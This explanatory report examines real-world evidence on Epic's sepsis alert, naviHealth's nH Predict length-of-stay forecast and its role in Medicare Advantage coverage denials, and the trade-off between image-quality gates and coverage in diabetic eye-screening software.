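In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the model depended on such clues. They scored it three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, each time discarding more of the later predictions. Of these hospitalizations, 4.9% involved sepsis. The strictest test kept only predictions made before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement.

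| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest test, the model did no better than guessing. In 85% of the septic cases, staff had acted before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so in most cases the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis could have come from the staff's actions.

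Part of the drop occurred because any model has less information to use early in a stay. The median number of orders on record was 22 before treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate this effect from any reliance on doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell further, as one would expect if it relied partly on doctors' orders. The test is also demanding, because a lactate order doesn't always mean that a doctor suspects sepsis. Even so, the results give no reason to think the first version could alert Michigan's doctors to cases they had not yet considered.

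### Why hospitals adopted it anyway

Hospitals had good reasons to want a sepsis alert. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes international treatment guidelines, strongly recommends screening hospital patients for sepsis. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, also encourages early treatment through a quality measure called SEP-1. A hospital that reports late treatment has a reason to install an alert quickly, but SEP-1 does not measure whether the alert gives doctors new information.

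Epic's model was also the easiest to install because it was already in the records software, whereas a competing model would first have to be connected to Epic's records. Epic says it does not charge for the model, and a proper test would have taken staff time that seemed unnecessary for a free feature. Wong, Otles and colleagues attributed the model's spread to ease of integration and loose federal regulation.

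In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems as much as $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's account of the investigation. Epic made the payments through the Honor Roll, a program it launched in 2017. Hospitals that started using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Glenn Cohen, who directs a health law center at Harvard, objected that Epic would boast about adoption rates it was "essentially paying for", and noted that the company had not published the criteria.

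Epic replied that the program is voluntary and encourages features that save lives. It confirmed that members had to implement a sepsis prediction model but said they could use another vendor's or build their own. Epic was therefore not paying hospitals specifically to choose its model, but a hospital not already using a sepsis model could meet the requirement most cheaply by switching on Epic's, which it already had. Epic also told critics that hospitals must validate the model before deployment, but the program requirement it described was only to implement one.

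Epic's Honor Roll program still pays grants to health systems. *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports grants of $748,000 to New York City's public hospitals and $261,000 to TidalHealth in Maryland. In 2026, FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000, according to *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (Becker's Hospital Review), and Temple Health in Philadelphia reported a grant of $418,000. The current criteria cover areas such as ease of use, data and analytics, and "staying current", which are too broad to show whether a sepsis model is still required.

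The payments are a visible incentive, the middle grade of evidence. They show that Epic rewarded adoption, but not that any particular hospital adopted the alert for the money. Sums like these are also small relative to a large health system's budget, and hospitals had a medical reason to act. Convenience probably mattered more, because a hospital could have the alert running long before it could finish a study of whether the alert worked.

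### Silent trials and local tuning

In 2022, Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use, according to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Both changes addressed criticisms by the Michigan researchers, whose conclusions Epic had disputed.

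The safest way to start is a *silent trial*, in which the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, ran the second version of Epic's model this way at nine hospitals from March to August 2024 before considering whether to use it. Hiding the scores kept bad alerts from harming patients and kept alerts from influencing the results. When doctors respond to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics, those orders can count toward the definition of sepsis, so the alert may be counted as correct partly because it prompted them.

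Silent trials are harder to run once a hospital depends on an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently at four health systems but could not, because clinicians were already relying on its alerts. They instead checked whether recorded sepsis had become more common after the switch to the second version, and found that it had not.

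*Local validation* means testing the model on a hospital's own patients, which is useful because hospitals can need different alert thresholds. In the same study, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of septic patients, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have caught far fewer with Emory's setting.

If a local test goes badly, a hospital can recalibrate the model by adjusting its scores to match the risk in the hospital's own patients. Recalibration can correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but it usually leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it does little to improve a poor AUC. To improve the ranking, the hospital has to retrain the model. Mass General Brigham did this with about 250,000 past encounters. After retraining, a score of 60 still did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

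Monitoring has to continue after launch, because a pandemic or a new laboratory routine can make earlier test results obsolete. Mass General Brigham's researchers calculated the model's performance for each week of the trial and found no decline. That is reassuring about ordinary drift, but less than six months of stable results can't show how the model would perform in another pandemic like Covid-19.

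Some hospitals told STAT that they spent at least a year refining Epic's sepsis model, and that patients then benefited from it. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally.

### How the second version performs

Epic's second version replaces the single formula with *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and worsening organ function. Three large independent tests appeared in 2026. Two used models that hospitals had trained on their own data. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's general version in a silent trial at three hospitals near Boston.

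| Test of version 2 | Local training | Encounters | AUC per encounter | Positive predictive value at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Yes | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

These AUCs are much higher than the 0.63 from 2021, but the difference overstates the improvement because many encounters in the recent studies were short emergency visits. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of patients went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily tell most of them from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. This is the fairer figure to compare with the 2021 Michigan result, since that study covered only hospitalizations.

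The second version still did better than the first at all four health systems when Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both on the same patients. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those systems. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier test from 2025, in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, where the second version also did better, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.77 for the first.

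The second version also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. In correctly flagged cases, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC for Sepsis-3 when they excluded scores from after cultures or antibiotics. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell considerably, from 0.89 to 0.75, though this is still well above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

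None of these tests can measure how well the model finds sepsis cases that doctors miss completely, where an alert could help most. Sepsis-3 identifies a suspected infection by the cultures and antibiotics that doctors order, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized would count as not having it, and an alert for that patient would count as false.

The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour. Epic advises hospitals to disregard early scores until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis before that point, so they had no reliable score in time. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded these patients from their accuracy figures, which cover only cases in which the model could have helped.

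False alarms also remain a problem. In the same study, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual way of calculating the AUC hides this burden, because it uses the highest score from a patient's stay, while staff have to respond to scores as they come in. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions hour by hour instead, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one.

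The other two studies also assessed individual predictions and found smaller drops. Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Local training may explain part of the difference, and the method may too, since Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them.

The studies also differ on how to make the alerts bearable. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a period after the first, and found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced their number. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence a later correct one. A hospital that adds a pause has changed the system it tested, so it needs to test the alert again.

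None of the three studies measured whether the second version saves lives. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that as of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

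## The nH Predict length-of-stay forecast and decisions to end coverage

nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such care for insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, since 2020. Doctors using Epic's sepsis alert still decided how to treat patients, but there is a dispute about whether nH Predict's forecast replaced human judgment in decisions to end coverage. Former employees say managers treated the estimate as the date payment should stop. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide.

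The insurers involved run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The government pays them a fixed amount per member, so they make more money when a member uses less care, but they must cover what traditional Medicare covers. That includes up to 100 days of rehabilitation or daily nursing in a skilled nursing facility for patients who need it. An average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

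### How the forecast works

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe how naviHealth makes the forecast. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. Staff run it while the patient is in hospital and again when the patient arrives at the nursing home.

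Several former employees found the forecast useful for planning. It also addressed a real problem. For decades, nursing homes had kept some patients longer than necessary because Medicare would pay. The Senate report cites research in which Medicare Advantage members received less of this care and did as well or better, though such comparisons mostly use data from 2018 or earlier.

The conditions under which nH Predict was tested are unknown. When STAT asked in 2023, naviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the forecast's accuracy, and it declined to say exactly what the database contains. Past stays are an imperfect measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable", because people also leave when they run out of money or have poor insurance.

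### Why an average fails as a cut-off

Suppose the software forecasts a 17-day stay for each of ten patients with similar recorded details. They actually need 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26 and 28 days, so the forecast exactly matches the group's average. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, four of the ten lose coverage while they still need care.

| Patients | Days needed | Days paid | Days lost |
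|---|---|---|---|
| Six who need 17 days or fewer | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| One who needs 19 | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| One who needs 22 | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| One who needs 26 | 26 | 17 | 9 |
| One who needs 28 | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| All ten | 170 | 143 | 27 |

The insurer pays for 16% fewer days, and all of the lost days come from the four patients who recover most slowly. The forecast errors cancel out on average, but a patient who goes home on day 8 cannot transfer the unused days to someone who needs 28.

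The forecast also becomes less useful as the stay goes on. A patient who still cannot walk on day 17 is clearly not average, and in this example the four patients who remain need almost seven more days each. Coverage depends on whether the patient needs skilled care today, and the current chart is much better evidence of that than an estimate made on admission.

A cut-off can also distort later forecasts. The ten patients' recorded stays would now average 14.3 days, so software that learned from those records would forecast about 14 days for the next similar patient. naviHealth has not disclosed enough about its database for outsiders to tell whether this has happened.

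### From forecast to payment denial

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, entered a nursing home in 2019. nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and on day 17 her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Ross and Herman report that she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

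Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents older patients in Wisconsin, testified to the U.S. Senate (*Senate Hearing 118-144*) that she repeatedly saw denials arrive just as the predicted length of stay ended. Her clients came to her because their insurers had stopped paying, so her cases can't show how often this happens. Walter's case also predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth.

UnitedHealth told STAT that medical directors decide whether to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria, and that naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor encourages employees to do so. As the company said, physicians had the final say under the procedure, and case managers could only recommend a denial. But in Walter's case, the physician relied partly on the forecast.

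The physician's review may also have been cursory. In 2021, naviHealth staff complained in internal messages that reviewers were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains reviewers to read every document.

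A training document from soon after the purchase told case managers how to respond if a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to explain that the forecast was based on comparable patients nationwide and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but the script still put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed with the forecast.

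### Targets for case managers

The most direct evidence of organizational pressure is the target naviHealth set for its case managers. In 2022, they were expected to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast days, according to internal documents obtained by STAT. For 2023, naviHealth narrowed the target to less than 1%. It applied to a case manager's patients taken together, so if the forecasts for ten patients totaled 100 days, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days.

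A combined target is less harsh than a limit on each patient. The ten patients in the example need 170 days in total and have a combined forecast of 170, so their case manager could meet the target without ending anyone's coverage early. But if the patient who needed 8 days is replaced by one who needs 30, the total becomes 192 days, 13% over the forecast.

Such variation is normal in a small caseload. One case manager had 27 patients when STAT visited. If their stays vary as much as those in the example, with a standard deviation of 6.4 days around a mean of 17, the typical chance deviation of the total from the forecast is

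6.4 / (17 × √27) ≈ 7%.

Bringing this down to 1% would take about 1,400 patients. A 1% target may therefore be reasonable for a whole company, but one case manager can easily miss it through bad luck, and an obvious way to correct the figure is to end other patients' stays sooner. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon returned to hospital, so a patient's relapse could improve a case manager's figure.

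A spokesperson for UnitedHealth's naviHealth told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The spokesperson said that if staff missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons. But one of the documents listed the target among an individual case manager's goals, and a presentation tracked a group of case managers against it month by month.

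Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. Two other former case managers, who asked for anonymity, described similar pressure. All three may have grievances, and naviHealth might have fired Lynch for the late paperwork alone. The documents are stronger evidence than their accounts, and the spokesperson's answer confirms that the target existed.

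The evidence that naviHealth measured its staff by how closely patients' stays matched a forecast is of the strongest grade. It is more direct than the evidence about why hospitals adopted Epic's alert, where payments for using such software were a visible incentive but not proof of motive. NaviHealth's own motive is a little less certain. Patrick Conway, who ran the Optum unit of UnitedHealth that oversaw naviHealth, said that most people would rather recover at home, which is probably true. He also co-wrote a 2022 paper reporting that naviHealth saved more than 20% per episode of care. Saving money and helping patients recover at home conflict only when a patient is not ready to leave.

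Senate staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers, but their report cites STAT for the targets and does not confirm them independently.

### Denial rates at three insurers

The subcommittee obtained figures, which insurers do not have to publish, on how often each company initially denied requests to admit Medicare Advantage members to skilled nursing facilities.

| Year | UnitedHealthcare | Humana | CVS |
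|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 4.5% | 19.0% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, denied these requests nine times as often in 2022 as in 2019. When requests for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals are included, its denial rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, while its rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The report found no sign that improvements in members' health explained the change.

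These figures are limited evidence about nH Predict. They count refusals to admit patients, whereas the main allegation is that the forecast was used to end stays already under way. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate had nearly tripled by 2020, before naviHealth began managing these requests for it in 2021. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare was also trying out other software, including a model that increased denials in early tests. The company attributed that increase to evidence missed in earlier reviews.

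According to a January 2022 presentation, a naviHealth coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide admissions and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited more recent data from the inspector general of the US health department. When people already living in nursing homes needed skilled care, naviHealth's denial rate was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers. It also denied these residents more than three times as often as its other members. These findings make it harder to attribute the denials to an industry-wide trend, but they again concern admissions rather than decisions to end coverage.

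### What successful appeals can show

Jeannie Fuglesten Biniek of KFF, a health policy research group, testified at the Senate hearing that Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 2 million requests for all kinds of care in 2021. Patients or their doctors appealed 11% of these denials, and the insurers reversed more than 80% of those appealed. That is about 220,000 appeals and at least 176,000 reversals, so the insurers reversed about 9% of all denials.

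People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or someone to help them, so unchallenged denials were probably correct more often. Biniek warned that the 80% might not hold if everyone appealed. But some patients who were wrongly denied were too ill to appeal. Insurers may also reverse denials for tactical reasons. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes that a case the insurer does not reverse goes to an independent reviewer, and that losing there can hurt a plan's quality rating.

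The inspector general's review of denials from June 2019 gives a better estimate because its sample did not depend on appeals. It found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many services and insurers, so it is not an error rate for nH Predict. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) discusses the "90% error rate" in social media posts, which is not an error rate for nH Predict either. To measure the forecast's errors, researchers would need to compare its dates with the days on which patients were ready to leave.

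Appeals also protect patients poorly while they are still in the nursing home, because a new denial can come within days of a successful appeal. Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against naviHealth in 2022. A third denial came a few days after the second win, and she lost that appeal. Her husband went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. The timing does not prove that a longer stay would have prevented the infection.

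### Medicare's rule and state law

Medicare was required to judge patients individually long before nH Predict existed. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge held that nursing home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that Medicare's contractors could not use unauthorized "blanket rules" to deny claims.

Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 apply this more directly to Medicare Advantage. An insurer may use its own coverage criteria only when traditional Medicare's criteria are not fully established. It can refuse nursing home care only if the patient does not meet Medicare's criteria for care in that setting. In February 2024, a government memo added that AI may "assist" in predicting a length of stay, but the insurer must base its decision on "the individual patient's circumstances".

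The rule therefore bars insurers from ending payment just because a forecast has run out. But insurers can still make forecasts, and the Senate subcommittee complained in its report that the memo did not explain how to keep them from influencing the person who decides. A reviewer can still write an individual assessment that ends coverage on the predicted date. The subcommittee recommended that insurers disclose how they use such tools and adopt internal rules to protect reviewers from the tools' influence. It also asked Medicare to collect denial rates for each type of care, because the overall rate can hide a sharp rise in one type.

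State laws address the same problem for other patients. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to base medical-necessity decisions solely on group data and leaves denials to licensed clinicians. A forecast based on similar patients is group data. However, federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so the California law offers little protection to the patients for whom naviHealth used nH Predict.

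### The Lokken lawsuit

The families of two deceased members, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023. Their *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the companies used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care they owed members. According to Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, the claims included breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, and unjust enrichment.

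On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim let part of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The surviving contract claims concern what the insurer promised its members, so the plaintiffs can argue that members paid for a review by clinicians and got a review driven by software. On that theory, the insurer's description of how it decides claims limits how it can use a forecast.

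In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' judgment, Law360 reported. The company had until April 29 to comply, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The records could confirm or contradict STAT's account of the targets, though the public may not see them before a trial.

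In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed on August 17, the plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their plans because they would not have paid as much had they known about nH Predict. This theory may spare each member from having to prove that a stay ended too early. In response, UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the company raised this defense more than a year after the deadline.

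The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. As of early December, no ruling on the new defense or class certification appears to be public, and no court has decided whether UnitedHealth used the forecast to end coverage.

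## Eye-screening software that refuses poor images

Medicare's rule against ending coverage on a forecast alone works only if reviewers follow it, whereas some software that screens for diabetic eye disease has a limit built in. It first checks the quality of each photograph and gives no result if the quality is too low. This *input-quality gate* is usage gating applied to one image at a time. In Thailand, Germany and India, it left a fifth or more of patients or photographs without a result, which gives clinics and software makers a reason to loosen it.

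### How the software grades a photograph

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. But fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Screening in a family doctor's office could reach more of them if software could read photographs of the retina without a specialist.

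Abràmoff and colleagues tested one such program, IDx-DR. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks that they show the right part of the retina and that the focus, color and exposure are good enough. If the photographs fail, the operator learns whether the field of view or the image quality was the problem. If they pass, a second algorithm looks for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines these signs to report whether it detected more than mild retinopathy.

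The quality check has to come first because blur or shadow can hide the small early signs of disease and make a diseased eye look healthy. Bad photographs are also common. In a US study covered by MDedge, some photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains, and 42.5% of retinal photographs taken in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics.

### The IDx-DR trial and the limits on use

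In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care practices. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. If the software rejected a patient's photographs three times, the operator widened the pupils with eye drops and could try three more times. Certified photographers then took wider images with another camera, and specialists at a reading center graded those without seeing the software's results. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial ended.

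The researchers could fully analyze 819 patients. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The trial was a harder test, partly because the reading center's images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's did. The software gave a result for 96.1% of the patients with a reference grading.

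In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. The decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the product to conditions close to those of the trial. The software is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it uses photographs from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. It is labeled for use in primary care clinics on patients without visual symptoms, and the maker must provide a training program for operators. If the software gives no result, the clinic must retest the patient immediately or refer the patient to an eye specialist. According to the summary, a patient whose images the software still cannot grade after eye drops may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy.

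In 2021, the FDA cleared an updated version for the same patients and camera, according to Innolitics. Digital Diagnostics now sells the product as LumineticsCore (*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, 2026) and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, 2026). But actual use may be modest. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites a US database of 107 million patients that recorded only 3,440 uses of the billing code for AI eye screening from 2019 to 2023.

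The FDA cleared a competitor to IDx-DR, EyeArt, in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* (2025) reports that EyeArt has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%. Another competitor, AEYE-DS, followed in 2022, at first for the same Topcon camera. AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) advertises that the product now works with portable cameras, needs one image per eye and can grade 99% of patients. These figures come from different trials with different patients, so they can't be used to rank the products, but they show that makers now compete on how few patients their software refuses.

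### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that results typically took one to two weeks, though MIT Technology Review reported waits of up to 10 weeks. Google had built software that could in principle give a result within 10 minutes and had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests.

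Beede and colleagues, most of them at Google, visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the eye-screening software. It rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse images below a certain quality. The nurses, however, were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The clinics also had to upload each image for analysis, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

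At first, the study's rules required every patient with a refused image to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. The rule also frustrated the nurses, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph. Doctors tended to dismiss the nurses' own readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. Some nurses had hoped that the software would back up their readings, but when it refused an image, they had no result to show a doctor.

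Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing images that the software rejected. Retaking an image can produce a better photograph, but editing is riskier because a brightened image might pass the software's quality check while still missing the details that were lost in the dark original.

Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that Google's researchers responded by having eye specialists review the refused images alongside patients' records and decide who needed to travel. The team also considered adjusting the model to handle imperfect images better and training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases.

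In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues report that the software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients. The program referred 31.5% of them for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Regional specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study is good evidence for using the software with specialist review but weaker evidence for a clinic that relies on the software alone.

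### Coverage and error

Two measures describe a gate. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the software accepts, and *error among accepted inputs* is the share of those on which it is wrong:

coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs

error among accepted inputs = wrong results / accepted inputs

Accepting poorer images usually raises both, because the additional images are the hardest for the software. Missed disease is the most serious error in screening, so the example below counts only that.

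Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people. It gets 700 clear photographs, 200 slightly blurred ones and 100 badly blurred ones, and one person in five in each group has the disease. The software detects 95% of cases in clear photographs, 85% in slightly blurred ones and 40% in badly blurred ones. If the software refuses a patient's photograph, the patient is referred to a specialist, who finds every case among those who attend, but only half do.

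| | Strict gate (clear only) | Looser gate (clear and slightly blurred) | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients accepted | 700 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Coverage | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Accepted patients with the disease | 140 | 180 | 200 |
| Cases the software misses | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| Share of accepted cases missed | 5% | 7% | 12.5% |
| Cases missed because refused patients stay away | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| All missed cases | 37 | 23 | 25 |
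| All missed cases if 90% of refused patients attend | 13 | 15 | 25 |

The strict gate looks best when judged only on the patients it accepts. For the whole clinic, it is the worst of the three when only half of the refused patients see a specialist, and the best when 90% do. In this example, refusing a group of photographs finds more disease only if the share of refused patients who see a specialist is higher than the software's sensitivity on those photographs. That share would have to exceed 85% for the slightly blurred images, but only 40% for the badly blurred ones.

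The example leaves out false alarms, which would probably also increase if the software accepted poorer images, and it assumes that patients the software flags go on to treatment. Its attendance rate of about half is realistic, though. In the study covered by MDedge, the follow-up rate was 58% in primary care and 80% in ophthalmology clinics.

In the IDx-DR trial, the software refused images from 33 patients who had a reference grading, and 10 of them had more than mild retinopathy. (The FDA summary counts 38 refusals, also with 10 cases.) If those 10 cases had gone undiagnosed, the software would have found 173 of 208, or 83%, below the trial's 85% goal. If clinics had referred all 33 patients, as the authorization requires, the service would have caught 183 of 208 cases, or 88%, but it would also have referred 23 more people without the disease, lowering specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%.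 The changes are modest in both scenarios because the trial had few refusals.

### Refusals outside the trial

Coverage can be much lower elsewhere. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. The staff didn't use eye drops and could not try again once the software refused a patient's images. It refused the images of 26.1% of patients, and the staff could not obtain images from another 10.5%, so 63.4% got a result.

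In the US trial, 64.7% of patients succeeded on the first attempt. The two studies had different patients, but their similar results suggest that much of the trial's 96% coverage came from retakes and eye drops. A clinic that skips those steps to save time is using the software in a way the trial did not test.

The hospital also went beyond other US limits, though these did not apply to it. Its patients were as young as 8, and some had already had laser treatment for retinopathy. Staff also used a second camera, made by Zeiss, but could not get images from 40% of patients with it.

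The patients without a result were often the ones who most needed an examination. Staff could not get images from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of patients overall. Cataracts, small pupils and old age also made failure more likely. The software's results exactly matched a specialist's examination for 54% of the patients it graded, but for 34% when Hunfeld and colleagues included those without a result. When it graded a patient differently from the specialist, the software usually overestimated severity, which leads to unnecessary visits more often than to missed disease.

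In India, Google's software has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant and colleagues, who include Google staff, checked 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. In gradable photographs, the software had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe retinopathy, and clinics referred every patient with severe disease. But it refused 20.9% of the photographs, while human graders found 13.1% ungradable. For patients over 60, it refused 32.5% of photographs.

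The software refused 947 photographs. The graders could not read 596, so they must have been able to read at least 351 of the ones the software refused. Having a specialist review the refused images remotely could have spared some of those patients a journey without changing the software's image-quality check.

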